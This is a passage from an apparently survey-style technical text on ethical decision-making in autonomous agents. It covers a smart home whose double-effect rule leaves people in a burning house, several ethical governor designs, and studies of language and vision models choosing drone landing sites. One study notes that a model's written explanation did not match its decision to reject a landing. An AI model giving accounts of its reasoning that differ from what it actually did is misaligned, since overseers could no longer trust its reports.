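| Do neither | No | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | No | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | No | 0 |
| Do both | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The researchers expected the house to do both. But if the program sets "the lights are on" to false, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. The lights are therefore a cause of people's safety. Since they also have a negative utility, they count as a bad means to a good end under the fourth condition, which forbids the evacuation.

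The other three options fail the fifth condition because none has a positive total. By default, Juno does nothing when no action is permissible, so it leaves the occupants in a burning house to avoid the downside of switching on a light. A governor that can only veto actions has the same weakness.

### Why approval would probably not have caught it

If the developers had asked a family to approve the model, the family would probably have agreed that electricity has a small cost, that safety matters ten times as much, and that nobody should use harm as a means to good. Each statement is reasonable, and the fault appears only when someone follows the chain from the lights to the exit and applies the fourth condition to it. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions themselves, and they think many people would have missed the problem even with the model translated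 into ordinary language.

The printed model contains two more obstacles, which the paper does not discuss. The model lists the lights being on, which has a negative utility, as an intended consequence of turning them on, so the second condition fails too. The only intended consequence it lists for an evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and it lists no utility for this. If unlisted utilities are zero, the evacuation has no good intended consequence, and the third condition would forbid it even in daylight. The full program may avoid both problems, but a family approving the printed version would have had to notice three faults.

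A model checker does not depend on anyone noticing. The property to check, in the notation used for the aircraft, is

□(B fire → ◇A evacuate)

which means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. This is a validation check, and the formula could still be stronger. A house that attempted an evacuation in the dark would satisfy it, although nobody would get out.

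### Moving the cost of the lights

At first, the researchers could not agree on how to fix the problem. By 2024, Dennis and Fisher were inclined to treat the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The electricity then has a utility of −1, and the lights have a utility of zero. If the program makes "electricity is consumed" false, people can still see and leave. The electricity is therefore a side effect of the rescue, so the fourth condition no longer forbids it, and the total is still 9. In the printed model, the designer would also have to list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation.

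This repair fits the principle, which has always distinguished means from side effects. But nothing in the house has changed, and the decision now depends on which of two closely connected facts has the value −1.

A designer could use the same move to excuse almost anything. In one variant of the trolley problem, somebody can save five people by pushing a man into the trolley's path. If the designer assigns negative utility to the man's death but not to his body stopping the trolley, the death becomes a side effect, because the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived. The program could then permit the push, which people commonly use the principle to condemn. Someone therefore has to review the causal model as carefully as the utilities.

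### The same house under two other theories

In 2021, Dennis and colleagues ran the smart home with a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one. The utilitarian agent permits only actions whose consequences have the highest total utility. The Kantian agent follows Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as means. An action uses someone as a means if it affects that person on the way to its goal. It treats them as an end if the goal itself benefits them. The agent permits an action only if everyone the action uses as a means is also treated as an end.

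The utilitarian and Kantian agents act differently when noisy children disturb a parent and switching on the games console would keep them quiet. The utilitarian agent switches it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent switches it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those. It leaves the console off if the parent wants to watch television, because the children's enjoyment of the game would not be the goal.

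The Kantian theory can forbid actions but gives no way to choose among those it permits. On an ordinary evening with quiet children, it gives no more reason to turn on the lights than to evacuate the house. The researchers therefore used the utilitarian theory to choose among the actions the Kantian one permitted.

Both agents provably satisfy the property about fire. For the Kantian agent, the proof shows that Kant's rule does not forbid the evacuation and that the utilitarian calculation then selects it. A developer who replaced an aircraft's ranking with a theory like Kant's would also need a second theory to choose a landing site.

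### How Juno brings in the context

The right values can depend on the situation even if the theory stays the same. Dennis and colleagues define a context by a guard, which is a logical formula such as "night", and an update, which changes the values when the guard holds. In one of their examples, a smart home gives a utility of 1 to a light being off, because this saves electricity. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. The agent turns a light off if the total is positive:

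- By day, turning it off does not affect visibility, so the total is 1 and the light goes off.
- In the evening, the total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the light stays on.
- At night, the total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off.

In each cycle, a Juno agent converts what it perceives into beliefs and infers further beliefs from them. It then starts with a default set of values and applies the update of every context whose guard holds. HERA computes which actions are permissible under the resulting values, and the agent selects and carries out one of them.

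Starting from the defaults each time prevents an old context from leaving values behind, as an old fuel report did in VEC123. But the guards still depend on the closed-world assumption, so a house with a broken smoke detector would never enter the fire context.

Several contexts, such as night and fire, can hold at once. Juno requires any two contexts that can overlap to give the same value to anything they both change. If the night context set the cost of leaving the house at 5 and the fire context set it at 0, the designer would have to rewrite one of them, for instance by restricting the night context to nights without a fire. This rule keeps conflicts from reaching the agent but does not resolve them, and the researchers leave conflicting contexts for future work.

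Within these limits, AJPF can check every combination and sequence of contexts. This is useful when users change the values themselves. If a family's new settings would stop the house from evacuating, the model checker can show them a situation in which this happens.

### Two flight contexts at once

Ethan's designers assumed that an aircraft is in only one context at a time. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues described what would happen if contexts overlapped. Suppose concern φ1 has rank 1 and φ2 has rank 2 in one context, while φ1 has rank 1 and φ3 has rank 2 in an overlapping context. The agent knows that violating φ1 is the least serious. If every plan violates either φ2 or φ3, it cannot tell which plan is better, because no policy ranks φ2 against φ3.

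A rank gives only a position within one list, so φ2 and φ3 are not necessarily equally serious even though both have rank 2. Comparing ranks from different lists can be misleading, even with the published policies. Suppose an aircraft low on fuel is descending to land when an intruder approaches, so both the landing and emergency avoidance policies apply. It can hold its course and risk hitting the other aircraft, or swerve towards a field with people in it. Hitting an aircraft has rank 4 in the avoidance policy, and hitting people has rank 5 in the landing policy. An agent that compared these numbers would treat hitting people as worse and risk the mid-air collision. But the runway policy, which includes both concerns, ranks hitting a manned aircraft as more serious than hitting people.

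Juno would not get stuck in such a case, but it could act on a comparison that nobody made. Suppose the designers of the two contexts give φ1 a utility of −1 in both, φ2 a utility of −2 in one, and φ3 a utility of −2 in the other. The contexts agree on everything they share, so they pass the consistency rule, and the agent treats φ2 and φ3 as equally bad. In Ethan, the missing comparison is at least visible, and a program could report it to the designers before the flight.

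The general policy could settle some of these cases. If φ2 comes from the concern about harming people and φ3 from the concern about damaging property, then φ2 is more serious in any context. But even a program that stored these links could not settle the case of the intruder and the field, where both concerns come from the one about harming people.

Dennis and colleagues suggest handling contexts that the designers did not foresee by representing each context as an agent too. On arriving at an unfamiliar aerodrome, for example, the aircraft would send its general concerns, but not its ranking, to the aerodrome's agent and receive a list of the outcomes that would violate those concerns there. Both agents would need to interpret the general concerns in the same way, and the aircraft would still have to rank any new outcomes that came from the same concern.

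### Several reasoners and one arbiter

The smart home's values concern different things, such as electricity, safety and the treatment of children, and no single method can assess them all. In 2018, Dennis and Fisher proposed a design with a separate evidential reasoner for each ethical feature of a situation. These reasoners assess the options and a single arbiter weighs their evidence, whereas Arkin's governor had only one such reasoner. This division suits their aim of verifying the judgement separately from the evidence. Dennis and Fisher say the design solves none of the practical challenges they list, but assigns them to different parts of the system.

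Cardoso and colleagues built a general version in Jason, a widely used BDI language, and describe it in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022). An execution agent requests a suggestion from every reasoner. Each reasoner sends the arbiter one action with a utility or a recommendation. The arbiter then chooses an action and sends it to the execution agent to carry out.

In the first case study, a person walks around a grid that contains patches of radiation, and a robot tries to protect them. A safety reasoner suggests approaching or warning the person. An autonomy reasoner suggests keeping away, especially if the robot has been close for at least four steps in a row, which the program counts as annoying. Suppose the person is annoyed and near high radiation, and the robot is not close. The safety reasoner suggests approaching and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with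 a utility of 3. The arbiter multiplies the safety score by 1.2, so approaching wins 3.6 to 3.

The team ran 200 steps with each of several pairs of weights. When they gave autonomy more weight, the person stepped into radiation more often. When they gave safety more weight, the robot annoyed the person more often but did not reduce their exposure to radiation, because the warnings already had high scores. A designer would probably not discover this from the weights alone.

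In the second case study, a smart home detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners each consider one action and answer yes, no or maybe:

| Reasoner | Action | When it answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Warn the parents | The parents are at home |
| Legal | Warn the authorities | It is illegal, it has happened before, and the parents are out |
| Privacy | Warn the teenager | It is the first time |
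| Reliability | Record the event | Recording is enabled and there is enough smoke |

The arbiter forwards every action that gets a yes. If there is none, it forwards the action marked "maybe" by the reasoner with the highest priority, in the order shown. In the sample run, only the privacy reasoner returns yes, so the house warns the teenager. The team had given the agents no information about the law or the parents, so under the closed-world assumption the program treated the smoking as legal and the parents as out.

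If the parents are at home and it is the first time, the safety and privacy reasoners both return yes. The execution agent then takes the first action on the list it receives, so the order of priority has no effect when two reasoners firmly disagree.

### What the separate reasoners cost

Dennis and Fisher's design has the reasoners assess the options that the underlying system proposes. In Cardoso's version, each reasoner suggests only its own action, so a good compromise may never reach the arbiter. Suppose an aircraft has three manoeuvres, and two reasoners would score them as follows:

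| Manoeuvre | Safety | Rules of the Air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Turn right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Descend | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Descending is the best option overall, but neither reasoner ranks it first, so neither suggests it. Ethan avoids this problem because it compares every plan on every concern.

The communication also takes time and can fail. With n reasoners, each decision needs n requests, n replies and one message from the arbiter, or nine messages for the four reasoners in the smart home. The arbiter counts the replies and chooses only after all have arrived. If one reasoner crashes, the arbiter keeps waiting, and an aircraft in an emergency would not have time for that. A designer would need to add a deadline and decide how the arbiter should treat a missing reply.

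Verification becomes harder for the same reason. Four replies can arrive in 24 different orders. The utilitarian arbiter replaces its current best suggestion only when it finds one with a higher score, so the order in which it considers suggestions with equal scores can decide the result. Either a model checker would have to explore those orders, or the developers would have to fix one, as the VEC123 team did by polling its subsystems in sequence. Cardoso and colleagues evaluated their system by simulation.

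Separate reasoners are justified despite this drawback when the evidence comes from different sources, as it does for privacy and physical safety, but a single simulator could assess most of Ethan's concerns.

### Moral rules apart from desires

The French project EthicAA also divides ethical judgement into parts, but within a single BDI agent. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes four stages. The agent forms beliefs and desires from the situation, then works out which actions it desires and which are possible. Next it uses moral values and rules to identify the moral actions. Finally it applies ethical principles, in order of preference, to decide which action is right.

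The agent stores its moral rules separately from its desires, so it can recognise an action as moral without wanting to do it. In the project's demonstration, an agent called Robin Hood wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and has a moral rule in favour of generosity to the poor. No action available to it is both desired and moral. It next prefers a moral action without immoral consequences, even an undesired one, so it gives to a poor man named Paul. The agent therefore has a positive duty to help, which is a kind of duty that Ethan cannot represent directly.

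A second example includes the principle of double effect. An agent is hiding a fugitive when a killer arrives and demands to know where the fugitive is. The agent can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer:

| Principle, from most to least preferred | Truth | Lie | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy double effect | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoid what a moral rule forbids | No | No | Yes |
| Do what a moral rule or desire supports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

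The agent refuses to answer. Refusing satisfies all three principles, so it would be the right choice however they were ranked, and the example does not test the ranking.

In the burning house, an agent that ranks its principles could move on to the next one if every option failed the principle of double effect, instead of doing nothing. If it had a moral rule in favour of getting people out of a fire, the last principle in the table would support turning on the lights and evacuating. Ranking makes the principles soft, just as Ethan makes individual concerns soft. But somebody has to rank the principles as well as write the moral rules and the causal model, and an error in any of them can change the result.

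### Who chooses the theory

When a system supports many ethical theories, someone has to choose one, and the choice can determine who gets hurt. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) presents a BDI agent for a road vehicle that cannot avoid a collision. A user can select one of five theories, within legal limits. In one simulated accident, the vehicle turns left under all five. In another, the utilitarian vehicle drives straight on and hits one person, while the Kantian and altruist vehicles turn left to protect pedestrians. The altruist vehicle's turn puts its passengers in greater danger.

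Millan Blanquel cites surveys in which most people approve of utilitarian cars but would not buy one, which suggests that buyers would often choose a setting that protects themselves. An unmanned aircraft has no passengers, so the conflict is between its owner and the people below, who have no access to the settings. A regulator would therefore have good reason to require either one approved theory or the full set of checks for every theory an operator could select.

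## Landing decisions by learned models and by BDI agents joined to them

The agents described so far choose using rankings, utilities or rules written before the emergency. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, argue that hand-written recovery rules will always be incomplete, because engineers cannot list everything that might go wrong over a city. They instead use a vision-language model to choose where a drone should land after an alarm.

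Earlier recovery systems have drawn two criticisms. Some steer the aircraft to an area that their designers declared safe in advance, and keep that destination even if people or vehicles move into it. Others learn from past recoveries, so they may fail when an emergency needs a manoeuvre or destination that those recoveries did not include.

### From a camera image to a landing site

Ortiz and colleagues decided against giving the model full control. Models sometimes describe objects that are not there, give inconsistent answers or respond slowly, and any of these could cause a crash. In their design, the model only judges how suitable a site is, and conventional software does the rest:

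1. A small neural network estimates depth from the drone's downward camera. The program finds flat regions, where the depth changes evenly, and cuts each one out as a separate picture. If it finds none, it divides the image into quarters so that the model can at least choose a direction.
2. The vision-language model receives up to five pictures, ranks them by suitability and explains the ranking.
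3. The program uses laser range data to locate the centre of the top-ranked site, and the drone flies there.
4. The model receives a close-up picture and approves or refuses the landing.
5. If the model approves, the drone descends part of the way and the cycle repeats, until the drone is within 5 metres of the surface and lands. If the model refuses, the cycle starts again. After ten rounds, the drone has to land anyway.

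The model's written instructions resemble an ethical policy. They require a site to be flat, clear of people and clear of obstructions, but if no site is perfectly safe, the model must choose the one with the lowest risk. The three requirements are therefore soft constraints, as in Ethan, except that nobody has ranked them. If the drone can reach only a sloping roof or a flat square with one person in it, the choice depends on the model's implicit ranking, which a regulator cannot read before the flight.

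### Fifteen safe landings from twenty starting points

The team tested the pipeline in a simulated city with moving cars and pedestrians. They began with two prepared scenes, each with one clear and one cluttered roof. GPT-5 ranked the clear roof first in all 20 trials of each scene. The much smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 20% of trials in one scene and wrongly refused 80% of the landings in the other.

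The researchers then ran the drone with GPT-5 from 20 starting points spread across the whole city. It landed safely 15 times, always on an open roof. In the other five runs, it landed on cluttered roofs twice and highways twice, and ran out of rounds once. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, about 53% to 89%. The same settings had succeeded every time in the prepared scenes, where one roof was obviously the right choice.

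In one run, the model chose an empty stretch of highway, and a car arrived while the drone was flying there. The close-up check detected the car and stopped the landing, but the model chose the same highway in each of the next four rounds. The drone landed on it when it happened to be clear. Ortiz and colleagues say the model's choice violated an explicit instruction to avoid highways, although the prompts they print contain no such instruction. An Ethan agent would also land on a road if every other site were worse, but its designers could find that out before take-off.

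In the run that reached the limit, the model misclassified pipes as birds and rejected an otherwise clear roof. Its written explanation made the mistake easy to find. However, an explanation may not match the decision. Two rounds earlier, the model rejected a landing even though its explanation described several open areas large enough to land on. A BDI agent's log is more reliable in this respect because it records the rule the program applied.

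### How far the objection to written rules reaches

Ortiz and colleagues' objection is convincing against a fixed library of recovery plans, but weaker against Ethan, which gets new plans from a planner and can rank any site the planner has labelled. Ethan's designers have to foresee the kinds of harm that matter, which are far fewer than the situations in which harm could occur.

Some component still has to recognise the harm at each site, and learned models have an advantage at this task. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, give the example of a school playground. It is flat and may look empty, but landing there is dangerous at ten on a weekday morning and may be acceptable at midnight. A hand-written planner would need separate rules for school hours, markets, football matches and public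 holidays.

Advocates of BDI agents reply that a learned model's choices are hard to inspect and harder to prove correct. Agiollo and Omicini write that most machine-learning methods rely on black boxes, which are almost impossible to verify or repair. If Ethan's policy produces a bad landing, a programmer can change a rank and run the model checker again. Ortiz and colleagues propose to correct the highway landings by emphasising the risk of traffic in the prompt, but they would need further trials to find out whether the new wording works.

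Establishing safety through trials takes many of them. If a system succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that a drone chooses a dangerous site less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a team would need about 3,000 successes in a row, and would have to start again after changing the model or the prompt. The trials would also have to resemble real emergencies, which is hard to arrange for events nobody foresaw.

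### The newest tests

*BEDI* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT models and two families of open models on drone tasks and found significant limitations. Developers have since replaced those models, so tests from 2026 are a better guide to current ones.

Hua and colleagues use a model to assess possible landing sites from aerial or satellite images. The model also receives map data about nearby schools, petrol stations and power lines, the time and weather, and safety rules such as keeping a distance from people. They wrote 200 questions, each with four sites, and asked human annotators to mark the best and worst. The model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro classified the best site as suitable and the worst as unsuitable in 68% of questions about a German city and 67% about a Chinese one. It called the best site unsuitable or the worst suitable, which counted as a serious error, in 11% and 8% of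 questions respectively. Without the map data, serious errors rose to 28% and 27%, so the model's performance depends heavily on information that a camera cannot supply.

The researchers say that the rate of serious errors falls to 5% if they leave out 80 edge cases, which involve subtle details of time or context and make up 40% of the test. The percentages imply 19 serious errors in total, about 6 in the ordinary questions and 13 in the edge cases, where the rate is about 16%. The higher rate is more relevant because learned models are supposed to handle edge cases better than written rules do.

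Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, tested ten models in simulation and flew five of them on a small real drone. The model receives the camera image and returns one of four commands: fly to a point, turn, think, or declare that the drone has arrived. An ordinary program carries out the command. These are the results for four of the models, with 160 simulated and 20 real flights each:

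| Model | Success in simulation | Success on the real drone | Time per step in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 45% | 3.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 30% | 2.9 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% | 10% | 1.4 s |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, after extra training | 31% | 55% | 0.6 s |

The large models did worst with moving targets. On the real drone, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed all ten of those flights and Claude Opus 5 failed eight. Park and colleagues attribute this to slow responses, made worse by the delay in the video and command links. In the outdoor simulation, the targets moved at only 0.3 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace.

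Small models had a different problem. Before its extra training, Cosmos3-Edge-2B came close enough to the target in 26% of simulated flights but never declared that it had arrived. A landing drone with this fault might hover over a safe field until its battery ran out. The extra training almost eliminated the problem, which shows that developers can correct a specific fault in a learned model, although they still have to check the correction by testing rather than by proof.

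None of these tests measured ethical choice. Park and colleagues tested whether a drone could reach a target. Ortiz and colleagues defined success as landing somewhere flat and free of hazards, and Hua and colleagues asked how suitable each site was. Nobody gave the models the choice from the low-fuel scenario, in which every site within reach puts people, infrastructure or the aircraft at risk.

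### Learned perception that supplies beliefs

In one combination of the approaches, a learned model turns images into beliefs and a BDI agent makes the decision. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on machine learning in BDI or similar agents. Only eight use it for sensing, and only seven for revising beliefs when new information conflicts with old.

As with any other sensor, proofs about the agent's choices still hold but do not show that its beliefs are true. The results from Hua and colleagues suggest how often a belief would be false if Ethan received clear(site) whenever a model approved an image of the site. In the German city, human annotators agreed with 83% of Doubao's approvals, so about one belief in six would be false. Only one in thirty of Claude Opus 4.6's approvals was wrong, but it also rejected half of the suitable sites.

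The better model depends on how many sites the aircraft can reach. If there are two suitable sites and the errors are independent, the chance that the agent believes neither is clear is

Claude Opus 4.6: 0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

Doubao: 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.05

In about a quarter of such emergencies, the agent using the cautious model would therefore consider sites where landing would put something at risk, even though a suitable site was available.

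Agiollo and Omicini add that neural networks can be overconfident, so a program should not simply convert their outputs into facts. They recommend research on beliefs that carry probabilities and on logics that tolerate contradictions. They also suggest using the agent's beliefs to direct its sensors. The survey includes systems that move a camera as part of the BDI reasoning cycle. An aircraft about to choose an empty road to land on could point its camera at the bend from which a car might come.

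### Learned choice among written plans

A learned component can also help an agent choose among human-written plans. The survey describes a system by Montagna and colleagues in which a decision tree trained on data suggests an action, and the suggestion becomes one of the agent's beliefs. The agent then either follows the suggestion or uses rules written by experts.

A model checker can treat the decision tree like a sensor and try every suggestion the tree might make, without analysing the tree. A proof made this way remains valid after the tree is retrained, provided that the agent still checks the guard of the suggested plan.

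But only properties that hold for every permitted plan remain guaranteed. Ethan would no longer be guaranteed to pick the most ethical plan if the learned component's suggestion could override the ranking. The designers could keep this guarantee by ranking the plans first and using the learned component only to break ties. In the low-fuel scenario, for example, it could choose between the road and the power lines when the policy treats them as equal. But the learned component would then have little influence, so the agent would gain little from it.

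*Integrating Symbolic RL Planning into a BDI-based Autonomous UAV Framework* (2025) changes how plans are made by joining a BDI framework for unmanned aircraft to a planner that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Its validation was software-in-the-loop, with the control software running against a simulated aircraft.

### Language models that propose plans

Ethan already requests emergency plans from an external planner, and a language model could serve as that planner. The model could propose manoeuvres that no programmer had thought of, and Ethan would compare them using its own policy.

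The proposals must be in a form that the agent can check. *PEACE* (2026) criticises systems in which a language model writes free-form code, because somebody must revalidate the code for every mission. It proposes a fixed set of actions that people can inspect and that is independent of the model's weights. Developers can then verify each action once, whatever plans the model builds from the set.

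*A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025) reports a failure that such checks would only partly prevent. A user asked a simulated drone to turn around, take a picture and then land. The model issued commands for a picture, a landing, a turn, another picture and another turn, in that order. A BDI agent could block the turns after landing with a guard that requires the drone to be in the air. But it would allow the picture before the turn, because taking a picture is a legitimate action and a guard cannot show whether the user wanted it at that point.

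*As You Wish* (2026), which plans missions for farm robots, addresses this problem with two language-model agents. One turns the user's request into a mission plan. The other turns the same request into a temporal-logic formula without seeing the plan, and the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. If one agent misreads the request, the plan will probably violate the formula. However, both agents use Anthropic's Claude, so they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and the plan would then pass.

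For ethical choices, the plans would also need correct labels, as they do with Ethan's original planner. If the language model labels its own plans, one mistake can produce both a dangerous plan and a label that marks it as acceptable.

### Five contracts for a search-and-rescue swarm

In *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, Bychkov (2026) proposes a design in which the aircraft keep learning during the mission. Each aircraft adjusts its own controller every 10 to 50 milliseconds. Groups coordinate through reinforcement learning every 0.1 to 1 second. The top level, where a BDI engine governs learning, runs every 1 to 10 seconds and changes the strategy of the whole swarm.

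The design consists of 22 contracts, each of which states what must be true before, during and after an operation. Five concern the BDI engine. Suppose a swarm is searching a flooded town, and the operator has asked it to cover two districts and deliver a life jacket:

| Contract | Requirement | In the flooded town |
|---|---|---|
| BDI-C1 | The list of desires has a maximum length | A hundred possible sightings cannot overload the planner |
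| BDI-C2 | Planning considers every task from the operator | The engine cannot forget the life jacket |
| BDI-C3 | Beliefs stay within a set distance of the truth | The believed position of a victim is nearly right |
| BDI-C4 | Each aircraft has at most one task | No aircraft has to search and deliver at once |
| BDI-C5 | Stalled progress or a new task triggers replanning | Fog slows the search, so the swarm looks for a new strategy |

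When BDI-C5 triggers replanning, the swarm tries out strategies in a fast simulation of itself. With Bychkov's typical values, it makes five learning steps of 0.5 seconds each and needs 2 seconds to distribute the result:

5 × 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 seconds

This is within the limit of 10 seconds that the design allows.

Bychkov's theorem says that if all the contracts hold, the swarm has several properties, including that it never enters a dangerous state and that every task eventually receives aircraft if capable ones are available. The BDI contracts support the guarantee about tasks. The safety guarantee rests on other contracts. A fixed decision structure checks for emergencies before it considers the mission, learning cannot alter the connections that encode collision avoidance, and a mask removes unsafe actions from the learned policy:

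π(a | s) = 0 for every action a that is unsafe in state s

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Learning cannot weaken this rule, so the guarantee still holds after training. But the rule requires a correct list of unsafe actions for every state. If every action is unsafe, the mask removes them all, which is the same problem a veto-only governor has when an engine fails. The emergency branch would then have to choose between harms, but the design does not rank them.

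BDI-C3 also makes a very difficult assumption, that the swarm's beliefs are wrong only to a limited degree. The contract cannot ensure that a camera detects a person under a tree. Checking BDI-C3 would require knowing the true state of the flooded town, whereas an engineer can verify the order of the emergency checks by reading a configuration file.

Bychkov offers a theoretical analysis and reports no simulations or flights. Bychkov plans simulations for the first two years, followed by flights with 10 to 30 aircraft. The analysis does not cover ethics, since the paper leaves the verification of ethical and legal constraints to future work.

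### How long each approach takes

BDI agents need little computing power. *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) describes a small ground robot that solved a maze using a program in the BDI language AgentSpeak. The robot completed 287 reasoning cycles in about 59 seconds, an average of about 0.21 seconds per cycle, including driving time. The program used about 6% of the robot's memory.

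| System | What it did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Ortiz and colleagues | Judged pictures of landing sites | 25.8 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ortiz and colleagues | Judged pictures of landing sites | 3.8 s |
| GPT-5, Park and colleagues | Chose one flight command | 1.4 s |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, Park and colleagues | Chose one flight command | 0.6 s |
| AgentSpeak maze robot | Completed one reasoning cycle | At most 0.21 s |

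GPT-5 took 18 times as long in the study by Ortiz and colleagues as in the one by Park and colleagues. This is probably in large part because Ortiz and colleagues asked for paragraphs of reasoning about each site, while Park and colleagues asked for a single short command. Written explanations make a model's choice easier to inspect, but they may also slow the model down.

The comparison is biased towards the BDI agent because a model's response time includes interpreting an image, whereas the maze robot received simple readings from line sensors. An aircraft with a BDI agent would still need time to recognise people and roads, and Ethan would also have to wait for its planner. However, a BDI agent can take such delays into account. *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020) describes an engine by Alzetta and Giorgini, connected to the robot middleware ROS 2, in which the agent considers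 goals' deadlines and plans' stated durations when it selects a plan.

The delay matters most when the aircraft is already coming down. Suppose an engine fails at 1,000 feet and the aircraft descends at 500 feet per minute, which leaves two minutes. Safe landings in the city test took 2.2 rounds on average, with two calls to the model in each round. If every call took the average time, GPT-5 would need

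2.2 × 2 × 25.8 ≈ 114 seconds

before counting any time for flying to the site. Gemini 2.5 Flash would need about 17 seconds, but it was less reliable than GPT-5 in the prepared scenes.

Hua and colleagues suggest doing most of the work before take-off by preparing a map of landing risks for the whole region from images and map data that change slowly. A BDI agent could use this map to adopt a provisional landing plan at once, and replace it only if the model returned a better-ranked site before a deadline. Developers could prove that this agent always has a plan as long as the map shows a site within reach, and that a late or missing result from the model never delays the landing. However, they could not prove that the map is accurate for a given field at the time of landing.
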